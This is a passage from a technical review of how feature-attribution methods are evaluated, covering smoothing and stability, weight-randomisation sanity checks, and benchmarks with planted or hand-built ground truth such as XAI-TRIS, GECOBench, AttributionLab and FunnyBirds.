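The usual remedy is to average attributions over noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does with gradients. In the example of the smaller number, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 changes the gradient at (1, 1.01) from (1, 0) to (0.53, 0.47), and swapping the two numbers now changes the attribution by 0.08 instead of 1.41. At (1, 3) the gradient stays at (1, 0), because noise this small never makes the second number the smaller one. Wider noise brings the attribution closer to a constant, so with a standard deviation of 10 the attribution at (1, 3) becomes (0.56, 0.44), although the output there depends only on the first number.

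*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) gives a general limit on how fast the attributions of SmoothGrad and a variant of LIME can change as the input changes. The limit is proportional to the model's largest gradient and inversely proportional to the width of the noise.

Whether greater stability reduces faithfulness depends on the amount of smoothing and on the faithfulness score. Yeh and colleagues found that modest smoothing improved both stability and faithfulness. For the gradient on handwritten digits, it lowered max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84 (lower is better for both). They proved that smoothing lowers infidelity under certain conditions, which are easier to meet when the attribution varies much more than the model. But on ImageNet photographs, the attribution they designed to minimise infidelity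 had by far the lowest infidelity (0.04) and the highest max-sensitivity (1.33) of all the methods. On the digits, the corresponding attribution scored best on both measures.

Decker and colleagues' weighted averages of several methods show a similar conflict. On one network, the average tuned for low infidelity had a max-sensitivity of 0.83, compared with 0.54 for the average tuned for stability. But the average tuned for stability did better on ROAD (see the previous section), so there is no single trade-off between stability and faithfulness.

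Gan and colleagues smooth with the median because a few extreme values can distort a mean. They compute attributions for noisy copies of the input, find a confidence interval for each feature's median attribution, and average the values inside it. For images, this made attributions much more stable but slightly worsened insertion and deletion scores on the original input. In one example, an attack on a photograph of an abacus made the map from layer-wise relevance propagation irrelevant to the object, and the method restored a plausible map. The confidence interval is arguably more useful than the smoothed attribution, since it shows which scores are too uncertain to interpret. But it covers only the variation between noisy copies, so a suppressor can have a narrow interval far from zero.

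### Scrambling the model's weights

An edge detector is a simple program that marks sharp changes of brightness in a picture. It uses no model, but Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found its output strikingly similar to some saliency maps. A person who sees the outline of a bird highlighted may accept it as the reason the network recognised a bird. They therefore proposed the parameter-randomisation test:

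1. Compute the attribution for a trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and compute the attribution again.
3. Continue layer by layer towards the input, until the whole network is random.
4. Compare each new attribution with the original one. If they stay similar, the method is insensitive to what the network has learned.

The gradient and Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM, failed because their maps barely changed however much of the network was randomised.

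Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on data with shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise its training examples, but it can't learn any real connection between images and labels. Compared with a network trained on the true labels, the gradient map changed substantially, while guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. The researchers compare this test to shuffling the diagnoses attached to a set of CT scans. If the explanations stay the same after the shuffle, they can't have shown anything about how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

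Results for integrated gradients were mixed. The outline of the bird remained visible after much of the network had become random, but the signs of the attributions were scrambled almost at once. Yeh and colleagues later randomised only the final layer of another network and measured the correlation between the old and new attributions:

| Method | With signs | Ignoring signs |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.17 | 0.57 |
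| Integrated gradients | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| Attribution designed for low infidelity | 0.13 | 0.28 |

The digit's outline remains after the weights are randomised partly because integrated gradients multiplies the gradients by the input. A black background of zeros therefore gets zero importance whatever the weights are. Edges can also come from the network's architecture. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single layer of small filters, in which the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. The same units are active throughout a uniform area and different ones are active at an edge, so edges stand out even when the filters are random.

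### Objections to the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images can determine the result of a randomisation test. If an image contains only a digit, a network with random weights may also respond mainly to the digit, so the correct attribution would be similar before and after randomisation.

Researchers built tasks in which a random network and a trained one should respond to different things. In one task, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the photograph from a fixed group of classes. Guided backpropagation and the gradient each highlighted both photographs for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one, so both methods passed the randomisation test.

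This refutes the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the model altogether. It doesn't show that the method is reliable on ordinary photographs, where nobody knows how much a correct attribution should change. Yona and Greenfeld conclude more broadly that a test all these methods can pass may be too weak to choose between them.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object to using the randomisation test to rank attribution methods, because its similarity measure gives noisy maps good scores. A method that produced new random numbers each time would get an almost perfect score, since its maps before and after scrambling the network's weights would be unrelated. Gradients in deep networks are also noisy, which may partly explain why they score well.

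They also object that scrambling from the output end leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake, nothing above them can respond to it either, so a correct attribution gives the lake no importance before or after scrambling. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay dominant. If one unit is ten times as active as another and a random weight gives it a positive effect on the next layer, then by their theorem the weaker unit has the larger effect only about 3 percent of the time. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry information past the scrambled weights. A method can therefore score too well on this test if its attributions change more than the model did.

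Binder and colleagues noticed the problem because the randomisation test's results conflicted with those of removal tests. When they replaced the top-ranked patches of 1,000 photographs with blurred copies, guided backpropagation and several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly beat the gradient and integrated gradients. Several of the researchers had helped develop layer-wise relevance propagation, so they had a stake in the outcome, and they admit that removal tests are imperfect too. But their argument about noise doesn't depend on removal tests. They accept that an attribution should respond to the model's parameters, and recommend using the randomisation test only to check whether it responds at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

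### The revised tests

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber et al., 2024) proposed two revised versions of the randomisation test. One of them, the smooth version, averages attributions over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing them, and randomises the network starting from the input end. These changes made gradient-based methods look worse and narrowed the largest gap in similarity between methods from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

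The efficient version scrambles the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the attribution becomes:

Score = (complexity after − complexity before) / complexity before

Complexity is the entropy of a histogram of the attributions, which is high when the values are spread evenly over many bins. The idea is that a random network should produce a less informative attribution. This version of the test ranked guided backpropagation above the gradient, reversing the original finding. It also ranked purely random attributions lower than the original test did, though not always last.

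Hedström and colleagues compared the tests by checking whether each one gave consistent results after minor disturbances to the inputs or weights and different results after severe ones. The revised tests were modestly better than the original. On a scale where 1 is perfect, each revised test beat the original in 12 of 16 comparisons, but all the scores lay between 0.52 and 0.74.

The efficient version also has a weakness. A histogram records how often each value occurs but not which feature has it. In the suppressor example, the gradient consists of two different numbers both before and after scrambling, so with enough bins its complexity stays the same and it scores zero, even though it equals the model's weights exactly in both cases.

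### What passing the randomisation test means

When Hedström and colleagues scrambled the network, the outputs of all ten attribution methods they tested changed to some degree, so all ten passed by the yes-or-no standard. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the test as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should satisfy. Some papers draw much stronger conclusions from the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, takes the low similarity after scrambling as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees".

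Passing the randomisation test supports only the claim that the attribution depends on the model, and only if random noise has been ruled out. Adebayo and colleagues note that the gradient of a linear model passes because it equals the weights. The gradient in the suppressor example therefore passes, and has perfect stability and zero infidelity, but it still ranks the suppressor first.

Stability and randomisation tests each catch some errors that the other misses. A constant attribution is perfectly stable but fails the randomisation test, while fresh random numbers pass the randomisation test but are unstable. Both tests can still miss an attribution that is wrong about the model. Suppose a programming error in the dialysis study attached each score to the wrong blood measurement, always in the same way, so that albumin's score appeared under haemoglobin. Max-sensitivity and the rank correlation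 between attributions before and after scrambling would not change, because both calculations only compare the method's attributions with each other. A removal test would have a good chance of exposing the error, since it checks the scores against the model's response to each feature.

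## Correctness tests with the answer planted in the data

If a programming error listed albumin's score under haemoglobin, anyone who already knew which blood measurements mattered would notice. Researchers can put themselves in that position by making the data themselves:

1. Generate data in which chosen features are associated with the target and the others are not.
2. Train a model on these data until it predicts new cases well.
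3. Compute attributions for the model.
4. Score them against the chosen features.

The model has to be good, because a model that has learned nothing gives an attribution method nothing to find.

The planted answer doesn't depend on any attribution method, but it describes the data rather than the model. Most of these tests follow the SAP, so giving importance to a suppressor counts as an error even when the model uses it. Knowing the right answer about the model with equal certainty requires a different approach, such as building the model by hand.

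### Scoring an attribution against the planted features

Testers usually ignore the signs of the attributions and use one or more of these measures:

- Precision takes as many top-ranked features as the tester planted and gives the share of them that really were planted.
- The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a random planted feature has a higher attribution than a random unplanted one. Chance is 0.5.
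- Earth mover's distance treats the attributions as piles of earth. It is the least work, in amount times distance, needed to turn them into equal piles on the planted pixels. Dividing it by the greatest distance between two pixels and subtracting the result from 1 gives a score where higher is better.
- Mass accuracy is the share of the total attribution that falls on planted features.

Suppose an image is a row of five pixels, and only the first two carry information about the target:

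| Attribution | Precision | AUC | Earth mover's score | Mass accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.10, 0.25, 0.15, 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| 0.90, 0, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 0.20 for every pixel | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.40 |

The attribution in the second row could be nearly perfect for a model that relies on the first pixel alone, yet its AUC is no better than chance. Its mass accuracy is high because omissions don't lower that measure. The earth mover's score doesn't distinguish it from the first row, and is 0.63 even for an attribution with no information, so the score is hard to interpret without a random baseline.

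### Linear images with suppressors

The experiments in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* used 100 datasets, each with 1,000 images of 8 × 8 pixels. As in the sensor simulation from 2013, the signal was in the two left corners and a distractor was in the two upper corners. Each image was a weighted sum of three parts:

x = λ₁·a·y + λ₂·d·ρ + λ₃·η

Here a and d are the maps of the signal and the distractor, y is the class (1 or −1), ρ is the random strength of the distractor, and η is correlated noise. The correct answer is the set of pixels where a isn't zero. The upper-right corner contains only suppressors. Raising λ₁ from 0 to 0.08 increased the classifiers' accuracy from chance to near-perfect.

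Without any signal, every attribution method had an AUC of about 0.5. As the signal grew, LIME and two versions of permutation importance levelled off at around 0.6, while SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation did moderately well. Pattern, FIRM and two extensions of Pattern to neural networks (PatternNet and PatternAttribution) approached a perfect score. In one example dataset, permutation importance and layer-wise relevance propagation gave the corner with only the distractor much more importance than the corner with only the signal.

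The researchers also measured precision with a cut-off high enough to exclude at least 90 percent of the unplanted pixels. A model may not use every planted pixel, so this measure largely ignores those with low attributions. The ranking of methods was similar, so low attributions for some planted pixels don't explain the poor results.

These results agree with the earlier formulas for two features. But as in the sensor simulation, the covariance between each pixel and the class is enough to recover the planted map without a model. PatternNet and PatternAttribution gave nearly the same map for a single image as for the whole dataset, although the map barely resembled that image. A method can therefore score almost perfectly by describing the dataset. A doctor who used such a method to explain why one patient's risk was 0.83 might get much the same list as for every other patient.

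### Shapes on noisy backgrounds

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2024), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended the test to non-linear problems. They generated 40,000 images of 64 × 64 pixels for each problem, using the T and L shapes from the game Tetris:

- In the linear task, a T near the top left or an L near the bottom right is added to the background.
- In the multiplicative task, the same shapes multiply the background instead.
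- In the rigid task, a T or an L can appear anywhere, rotated by any multiple of 90 degrees.
- In the exclusive-or task, both shapes appear in every image, each either brighter or darker than the background. The class depends on whether they match.

The backgrounds were independent noise, blurred noise or photographs. Blurring creates suppressors because pixels just outside the shape then share noise with the pixels inside it, and a model can use the outer pixels to remove that noise.

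Neither shape in the exclusive-or task would meet the SAP, just as neither coin flip would. Clark and colleagues still count the shapes as the right answer because they also accept features that determine the class by construction. This is sensible, but they are wrong to say that their criterion matches the earlier definition for this task.

They tested 16 attribution methods on three kinds of model, each required to reach about 80 percent accuracy. In many cases, no more than half of the attribution fell on the shapes. Average mass accuracy exceeded 0.8 only for a convolutional network (the standard type for images) on the rigid task, where layer-wise relevance propagation, integrated gradients and a gradient-based version of SHAP reached that level on some backgrounds. LIME failed on every task. PatternNet and PatternAttribution again did well on the linear task but poorly when the shapes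 moved around. With blurred noise, a simple edge detector that did not use the model beat nearly every method on the rigid and exclusive-or tasks.

Most methods did worse on blurred noise than on independent noise, which Clark and colleagues attribute to suppressors. But they had also adjusted the strength of the shapes to reach the required accuracy. In the multiplicative task, the shapes had a weight of 0.64 on independent noise and 0.04 on blurred noise, so the lower scores could partly reflect fainter shapes. Gjølbye and colleagues later avoided this problem in the exclusive-or task by keeping the weight at 0.2 while gradually replacing independent noise with blurred noise. Every method except their own got worse, so the correlations in blurred noise harm attributions even when the shapes are equally strong.

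### Gendered sentences

*GECOBench* (Wilming, Dox and colleagues, 2026) plants the answer in text. It takes 1,610 sentences about people from Wikipedia pages on classic books and has a female, a male and a non-binary version of each, which the model has to tell apart. There are two datasets. In "She touches the heart of her Aunt", one changes only the words that refer to the subject, "she" and "her", while the other also changes "Aunt".

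The three versions differ only in the altered words, so a model that ignored those words would be right only a third of the time. After training, variants of the language model BERT were right 90 to 99 percent of the time on the first dataset and about 99 percent or more on the second. These models must therefore use the altered words, though they may use others as well.

On the first dataset, most attribution methods had a mass accuracy below 0.25. Scores on the second were often higher, but the score expected by chance is higher too. Equal attributions for all seven words in the example would score 2/7, or 0.29, on the first dataset and 3/7, or 0.43, on the second. The first dataset is also a questionable test. A model has to work out who the subject is, and unaltered words help it do so, but any importance given to those words counts as an error.

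Integrated gradients did best relative to random attributions across the BERT models. No method beat the covariance between each word and the class, which does not depend on the model and gives a word the same importance wherever it appears.

Retraining BERT's embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent words, improved the attributions. Wilming and colleagues see this as evidence that gender bias from BERT's original training affects the attributions. For example, BERT may associate "kitchen" with women. But if the model responds to "kitchen", an attribution that highlights the word is correct about the model, even though the test counts it as an error. A low score could therefore reflect a biased model or a bad attribution method.

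A small network trained only on these sentences, and so never exposed to such bias, had much better attributions. This supports the bias explanation, but the network also had just one attention layer, so its simplicity may have helped.

### Methods that try to remove suppressors

Gjølbye and colleagues used the Tetris shapes to test PatternLocal, their method for correcting local attributions with nearby training cases. It clearly beat the other attribution methods on the exclusive-or and rigid tasks, but edge detectors matched or beat it on the rigid task with blurred noise.

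They had tuned the adjustable methods in up to 200 trials on separate validation images, choosing the settings whose attributions came closest to the planted answer. PatternLocal had four settings to tune, LIME had one and the gradient had none. A hospital has no planted answer to tune against, so users there should probably expect worse results from PatternLocal than these.

The results were mixed on a second benchmark, in which a network classified artificial lesions in brain scans by their shape. The table gives the earth mover's distance, as a fraction of its maximum, and the share of attribution outside the lesions. Lower is better for both. "Strongest only" keeps only attributions above 0.9 on a scale with a maximum of 1.

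| Method | Distance, all attributions | Share outside, all attributions | Distance, strongest only | Share outside, strongest only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.102 | 0.898 | 0.158 | 0.554 |

Gjølbye and colleagues argue that testing only the strongest attributions is more realistic, since users look at those. On this test, PatternLocal has the shortest distance, but integrated gradients still places much more of its attribution on the lesions. The results for integrated gradients vary greatly from scan to scan. These findings don't support the paper's conclusion that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both benchmarks.

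Another approach is to remove the correlations from the data before training. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues tried five transformations on small versions of the Tetris images with blurred noise in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026). Most were forms of whitening, which turns the features into uncorrelated ones with equal variance. With three of the five, average precision and earth mover's scores nearly returned to their levels for independent noise. The gains varied across attribution methods, and the other two, including partial regression, helped less.

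Their analysis of the two-feature suppressor example gave the opposite ranking. There, only partial regression led the best classifier to give the suppressor a weight of zero. It replaces each feature with what is left after predicting that feature from the others. With the numbers used earlier, the new features are

x₁′ = x₁ − 1.01x₂

x₂′ = x₂ − 0.28x₁

The first new feature is proportional to the best classifier's output, so the classifier needs no other feature. An attribution map would assign no importance to the second new feature, x₂′, and would look correct. But the prediction still depends on the original x₂, which preprocessing has subtracted from x₁. x₂′ also contains −0.28z, so it is no longer independent of the target.

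Whitening can thus improve a score by changing what each position in the map stands for. It also requires training a new model on the transformed data, so a hospital can't use it to check whether the attributions for its current model are right.

### Watermarks with different roles in training

In a well-known 2019 study, layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted a photographer's watermark when a model distinguished horses from cars. The watermark appeared more often in one class than in the other, and the study took the highlight as a sign that the model relied on the watermark. *Feature salience* (2026) tested whether the method would have highlighted it anyway.

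They took 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs and made three training sets. In one, a translucent watermark appeared on 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats, so it was informative. In another, it appeared on half of each, so it was uninformative. The third had no watermarks. They trained convolutional networks on each set and tested them on all three kinds of images. The table shows how often a network scored a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat:

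| Watermark in training | Tested with informative watermark | Tested with uninformative watermark | Tested without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Uninformative | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Absent | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks trained with an informative watermark relied on it, since their performance fell to 0.79 when it stopped being informative. The networks trained with an uninformative watermark did equally well on all three tests.

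The researchers then made two copies of each test photograph, one with the watermark and one without. For each copy, they divided the average attribution in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. The ratio was around 2 with the watermark and 1 without it, for all three kinds of training.

They measured how much of the variation in this ratio each factor explained, as R² in percent. Deconvolution is a modified gradient method, and ε and αβ are two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP):

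| Factor | Deconvolution | Integrated gradients | Gradient SHAP | LRP-ε | LRP-αβ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark present in the test image | 45 | 64 | 63 | 67 | 54 |
| Training: informative or uninformative | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Training: uninformative or absent | 33 | 13 | 13 | 10 | 17 |
| Training: all three kinds | 31 | 11 | 10 | 8 | 15 |

The figure of at most 3 percent applies only to the comparison between informative and uninformative watermarks. Training made more difference when the comparison included networks never trained on watermarks, and the watermark received the most importance in those networks.

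The researchers conclude that the attributions mainly reflect salience, meaning how much something stands out in the test image, and are largely independent of the model. As evidence, they note that the watermark's presence also explained 39 percent of the variation for an edge detector and 51 percent for the raw pixel values, neither of which involves a model.

Part of this conclusion goes too far. If the model responds to a watermark, a correct attribution should also change when one appears, so the high R² for its presence isn't an error in itself. The networks trained without watermarks did respond to them, since their performance dropped from 0.90 to 0.87 when watermarks appeared at random, so the importance attributed to the watermark may have been accurate. Comparing each attribution with the change in the network's output when the watermark is added would test this directly.

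The comparison between informative and uninformative watermarks is much more damaging. One group of networks had learned a harmful shortcut and the other hadn't, yet their attributions were almost the same. A user who saw the watermark highlighted could not have told which kind of network it was. The same problem could affect the earlier X-ray study. Side markers are bright letters with sharp edges, so an attribution method might highlight them even for models that don't rely on them. DeGrave and colleagues provided better evidence that their model relied on the markers when they swapped them and the output changed.

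The researchers repeated the test with inverted colour codes, so that 1 stood for black and 0 for white, but kept the pictures the same. For gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, the watermark now lowered the importance of its area instead of raising it. The same happened with integrated gradients for networks trained with watermarks. One likely reason, at least for integrated gradients, is that the method compares each image with a baseline, usually zero, which is a black image in the original code and a white one in the inverted code. Both maps may be correct for their own baselines, but few users would realise that the colour code determines which baseline image is used.

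A second experiment changed the lightness of whole images in a set of 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles. All the methods except deconvolution gave more importance to lightness in brighter images and less in darker ones, whether or not lightness had been informative in training. Deconvolution gave extra importance to both darkened and brightened images only when lightness was informative, as a user would want.

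All these results come from one type of network, with each method at its default settings. The researchers also didn't control for the cats, dogs and other objects in the photographs, and the methods may have given these even more importance than the watermark.

### Whether the model uses the planted features

Tests with planted answers assume that a good model learns the planted rule. Faber and colleagues (2021) challenged this in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, which concerns graph neural networks. These networks make predictions from points joined by links, such as the atoms in a molecule. Testers plant a small pattern of points and links, called a motif, and check whether the attribution highlights it. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) and *GNNInterpreter* (2022) describe several ways in which this can mislead:

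- The model may not use the motif. If every graph contains either motif A or motif B, a network can look only for B and answer "A" by default. A correct attribution then never highlights A.
- The evidence may be redundant. If several motifs reveal the class, comparing the attribution with just one of them can make a correct result look wrong.
- A trivial method may succeed. Highlighting the nearest points can score well without reflecting anything the network does.
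- The network may be poor, so that a bad score reflects its training and not the attribution method.

*Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) also identifies common pitfalls in how researchers generate synthetic graphs and score explanations. For example, if the motif is a "house" (a square with a triangle on top) and triangles are rare elsewhere in the graphs, a model could predict well by detecting just the triangle. An attribution that highlights only the triangle would then be completely right about that model.

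To avoid these problems, Faber and colleagues proposed three datasets, called infection, community and saturation. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) introduced ShapeGGen, a program that generates graphs for the same purpose, and used it with other data to test eight explanation methods. Careful design can rule out redundant motifs and trivial answers, but researchers still have to check what each trained network learned.

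Another reply is to use measures that don't penalize omissions, as the image and text benchmarks do. In the linear task of *XAI-TRIS*, Clark and colleagues also count attribution to the place where the absent shape would have been as correct, because the shape's absence is just as informative. Such measures avoid penalizing a correct attribution when the model uses only some of the planted features, but they can also give high scores to incorrect attributions. In the five-pixel example, the attribution with 90 percent on the first pixel has a mass accuracy of 0.90 even if the model uses only the second.

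*GNNInterpreter* generates a graph meant to show the patterns a network associates with a class, then checks whether the network assigns that graph to the class with a probability near 1. Redundant evidence is not a problem for this test, but the test is similar to a sufficiency test and does not use a planted or otherwise independently known answer.

A better solution is to make the planted feature indispensable. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) modified real images and text with this aim in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, and Zhou and Shah's experiment with planted words used the same idea. Suppose a tester gives photographs random labels, 0 or 1, and then adds a small mark to every photograph labelled 1. Only the mark can now predict the label. If it changes the model's answer for a share u of new photographs, the model can be right about all of those but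 only half of the rest:

accuracy ≤ u + (1 − u)/2, so u ≥ 2 × accuracy − 1

A model with 98 percent accuracy must therefore respond to the mark in at least 96 percent of photographs. If an attribution method usually gives the mark no importance, it is wrong about the model as well as the data. The cat and dog photographs don't guarantee this, since a network can recognise the animals without the watermark. Even a model that must respond to the mark may also respond to other parts of the photograph, so importance given to those parts isn't necessarily a mistake.

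### Synthetic data and real data

A method that finds planted shapes may still fail on real data. *Feature salience* warns that artificial objects often stand out more than the features that matter in practice, which would make attribution methods look better than they are. Clark and colleagues say the same about their rigid task, where the shapes had to be strong for the models to learn it. The convolutional network's attributions got their best scores on this task.

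Edge detectors also performed differently on the two benchmarks that Gjølbye and colleagues used. They matched or beat the best attribution methods in one setting on the Tetris shapes, which have clear outlines. On the brain scans, where the lesions were diffuse, nearly all of the edge detectors' strongest attributions fell outside the lesions. A ranking from one artificial dataset therefore can't be assumed to hold on another, let alone in clinical use.

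*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* does not claim that its numerical results hold in general, and recommends building simulations for each application. The dialysis researchers could keep their patients' real blood measurements and use a known formula to simulate which patients die, much as Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response from real gene measurements.

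This would preserve realistic correlations but make the correct answer less clear. If the formula used the red cell count, haemoglobin would also be associated with the artificial deaths, because the two measurements are correlated. Both could then receive importance under the SAP. The tester could instead count only the features in the formula as correct, but a model might predict just as well from haemoglobin, and an attribution that correctly gave haemoglobin importance would then get a bad score.

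## Correctness tests with the answer in the model

A model trained on data with planted features may not use all of them. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images with informative objects in the centre and at the edge. The network classified every training image correctly but used only the objects at the edge.

A tester can avoid this uncertainty by asking a question about the model itself and computing the answer. To do this, the tester can build the model by hand or ask a narrow question about a trained model, such as whether its output rises when one feature rises.

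### A network that counts colours

Zhang and colleagues set every weight of an image network by hand. Each image has patches of several colours on a dark grey background, and the network must identify the colour that covers the most pixels. Each pixel has red, green and blue values, which are whole numbers from 0 to 255.

The network uses a standard unit, ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Two combinations of these units detect a whole number N:

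I₍>i₎(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

I₍N₎(x) = ReLU(I₍>N−1₎(x) − I₍>N₎(x))

For whole numbers, the first is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise, so the second is 1 only if x equals N. A detector for the colour (R, G, B) combines three of them:

C(r, g, b) = ReLU(I₍R₎(r) + I₍G₎(g) + I₍B₎(b) − 2)

A pixel that matches orange, (255, 127, 0), on all three numbers gives 3 − 2 = 1, and a pixel that matches on only two gives 0. Later layers count the detections of each colour and turn the counts into probabilities. One version has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters. Zhang and colleagues can also add units that respond erratically to colours outside the design, to imitate how a trained network behaves on unfamiliar inputs.

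The right answer follows from the construction. Pixels of the explained colour raise its probability, pixels of the other patch colours lower it, and background pixels do neither. Zhang and colleagues compare attributions with this answer using two measures:

precision = Σ|aⱼgⱼ| / Σ|aⱼ|

recall = Σ|aⱼgⱼ| / Σ|gⱼ|

Here aⱼ is the attribution of pixel j, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and gⱼ is 1, −1 or 0 according to the right answer. Precision is the same as mass accuracy in the previous section, while recall also penalises omissions. A method fails if its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is below 0.5. One failure is enough to refute the claim that a method works on all networks of this type, but one pass doesn't prove it.

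The answer treats all patch pixels as equally important, but this is exactly true only for pixels of the same colour. Suppose the patch has five pixels of one colour, four of a second and one of a third, and the tester explains the probability of the first colour. Removing a pixel of the second colour raises that probability by 0.145, while removing the only pixel of the third raises it by 0.006. An attribution that listed the exact effect of removing each pixel would have perfect precision but a recall of 0.75.

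### AttributionLab's results by method

In this table, DeepSHAP is a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks. IBA and ExPerturb look for the parts of an image that a network needs. IBA masks the network's internal activity, while ExPerturb masks the image.

| Method | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | When the test ignores signs | When it scores positive or negative pixels separately |
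| LIME | With image segments from the program SAM | With segments from the Felzenszwalb algorithm |
| Integrated gradients | With the background colour as baseline | With a black baseline |
| Occlusion | With the background colour as replacement | With a black replacement |
| Grad-CAM, IBA, ExPerturb | On positive pixels, against a blurred answer | Not designed to show negative pixels |

DeepSHAP often gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of similar colour. These are probably errors, because turning a pixel into the target colour never lowers that colour's count. LIME gives every pixel in a segment the same value, so when a segment crosses the edge of a patch, LIME also assigns importance to background pixels.

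The results for integrated gradients and occlusion depend on how the tester defined the correct answer, which here is based on what happens when a pixel turns into background. Occlusion with the background colour makes almost exactly that change, so it should do well. Integrated gradients with that colour as its baseline necessarily assigns zero to background pixels. Zhang and colleagues conclude that future work should look for the correct baseline, but an ordinary photograph has no designated background colour, so the user still has to decide what to compare it with.

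The network also differs from a trained one in a way that could affect the results. Its orange detector responds fully to (255, 127, 0) and not at all to (255, 127, 1), two colours that a trained network would almost certainly treat alike. If integrated gradients uses 50 points between the grey background and orange, the red value changes by almost five units per step, so the calculation could skip most of the narrow range where the detector responds. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their network doesn't fully resemble a trained one. They tested only image tasks and no transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

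### Birds with removable parts

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, used trained networks but kept full control of the images. They designed 50 cartoon bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings, and generated 50,000 training images and 500 test images. The program that draws the birds can also redraw any of them without its beak.

They removed a random number of parts from the birds in half of the training images, so that the networks were also trained on incomplete birds. They counted every species that fitted the remaining parts as correct. This largely avoids the out-of-distribution problem of ordinary removal tests.

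They then removed one part at a time and recorded how much the network's score for the species fell. For each image, they compared the ranking of the five parts by these falls with their ranking by attribution. The average rank correlations, where 0 means no relationship, were:

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| RISE | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
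| Grad-CAM | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Gradient × input | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

VGG16 and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks, and ViT-B/16 is a transformer. The best attribution method differs between the networks, so a ranking from one may not hold for another.

The methods were much better at separating parts that mattered from parts that didn't. Integrated gradients scored between 0.86 and 0.95 out of 1 on a combined measure of this. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the methods may be unable to convey relative importance reliably, or that one number per part may be too simple a description of the network.

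The second explanation is plausible because the birds contain redundant information. The parts allow 2,592 combinations and only 50 are species, so a few parts are often enough to identify a bird. Removing any one part might therefore have little effect on a network, as when the model in the A-B-C example lost A but kept B. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes a simplified model that handles each part separately. Their "ground truth" reliably measures the effect of removing one part, but an attribution can disagree with it because it measures something else.

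### A decisive feature with a SHAP value of zero

For a small model, researchers can use logic to work out which features determine an output. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a model with two continuous features in which fixing the first guarantees the output to within a small tolerance, whatever the value of the second. Yet the SHAP value is 0 for the first feature and 1/2 for the second.

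A simpler model gives the same values. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent coin flips, coded as 0 or 1. The model returns 1 whenever x₁ is 1. If x₁ is 0, it returns 2 when x₂ is 1 and −2 when x₂ is 0. For the input (1, 1), x₁ = 1 alone guarantees the output of 1, so changing x₂ has no effect.

SHAP nevertheless gives x₁ a value of zero. Learning x₁ first raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, while learning it after x₂ lowers the expected output from 1.5 to 1, and the two shifts cancel. Zero is the correct average of these shifts, but it would mislead anyone who took it to mean that x₁ didn't matter to this output.

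### Attributions as evidence for a conclusion

People usually want to draw a conclusion from an attribution. If albumin has a large positive attribution, for instance, a doctor might conclude that the predicted risk would rise if albumin rose. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) tests such conclusions directly. Running the model shows whether the output rises when the feature changes by a stated amount.

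The true positive rate is how often the user concludes "rises" when the output does rise, and the true negative rate is how often the user concludes "doesn't rise" when it doesn't. If the user ignores the attribution and guesses, the two rates always add up to 1. For example, guessing "rises" 70 percent of the time gives a true positive rate of 0.7 and a true negative rate of 0.3.

The theorem has three conditions:

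- The method is complete. Its attributions add up to the difference between the output and a reference output, such as the average.
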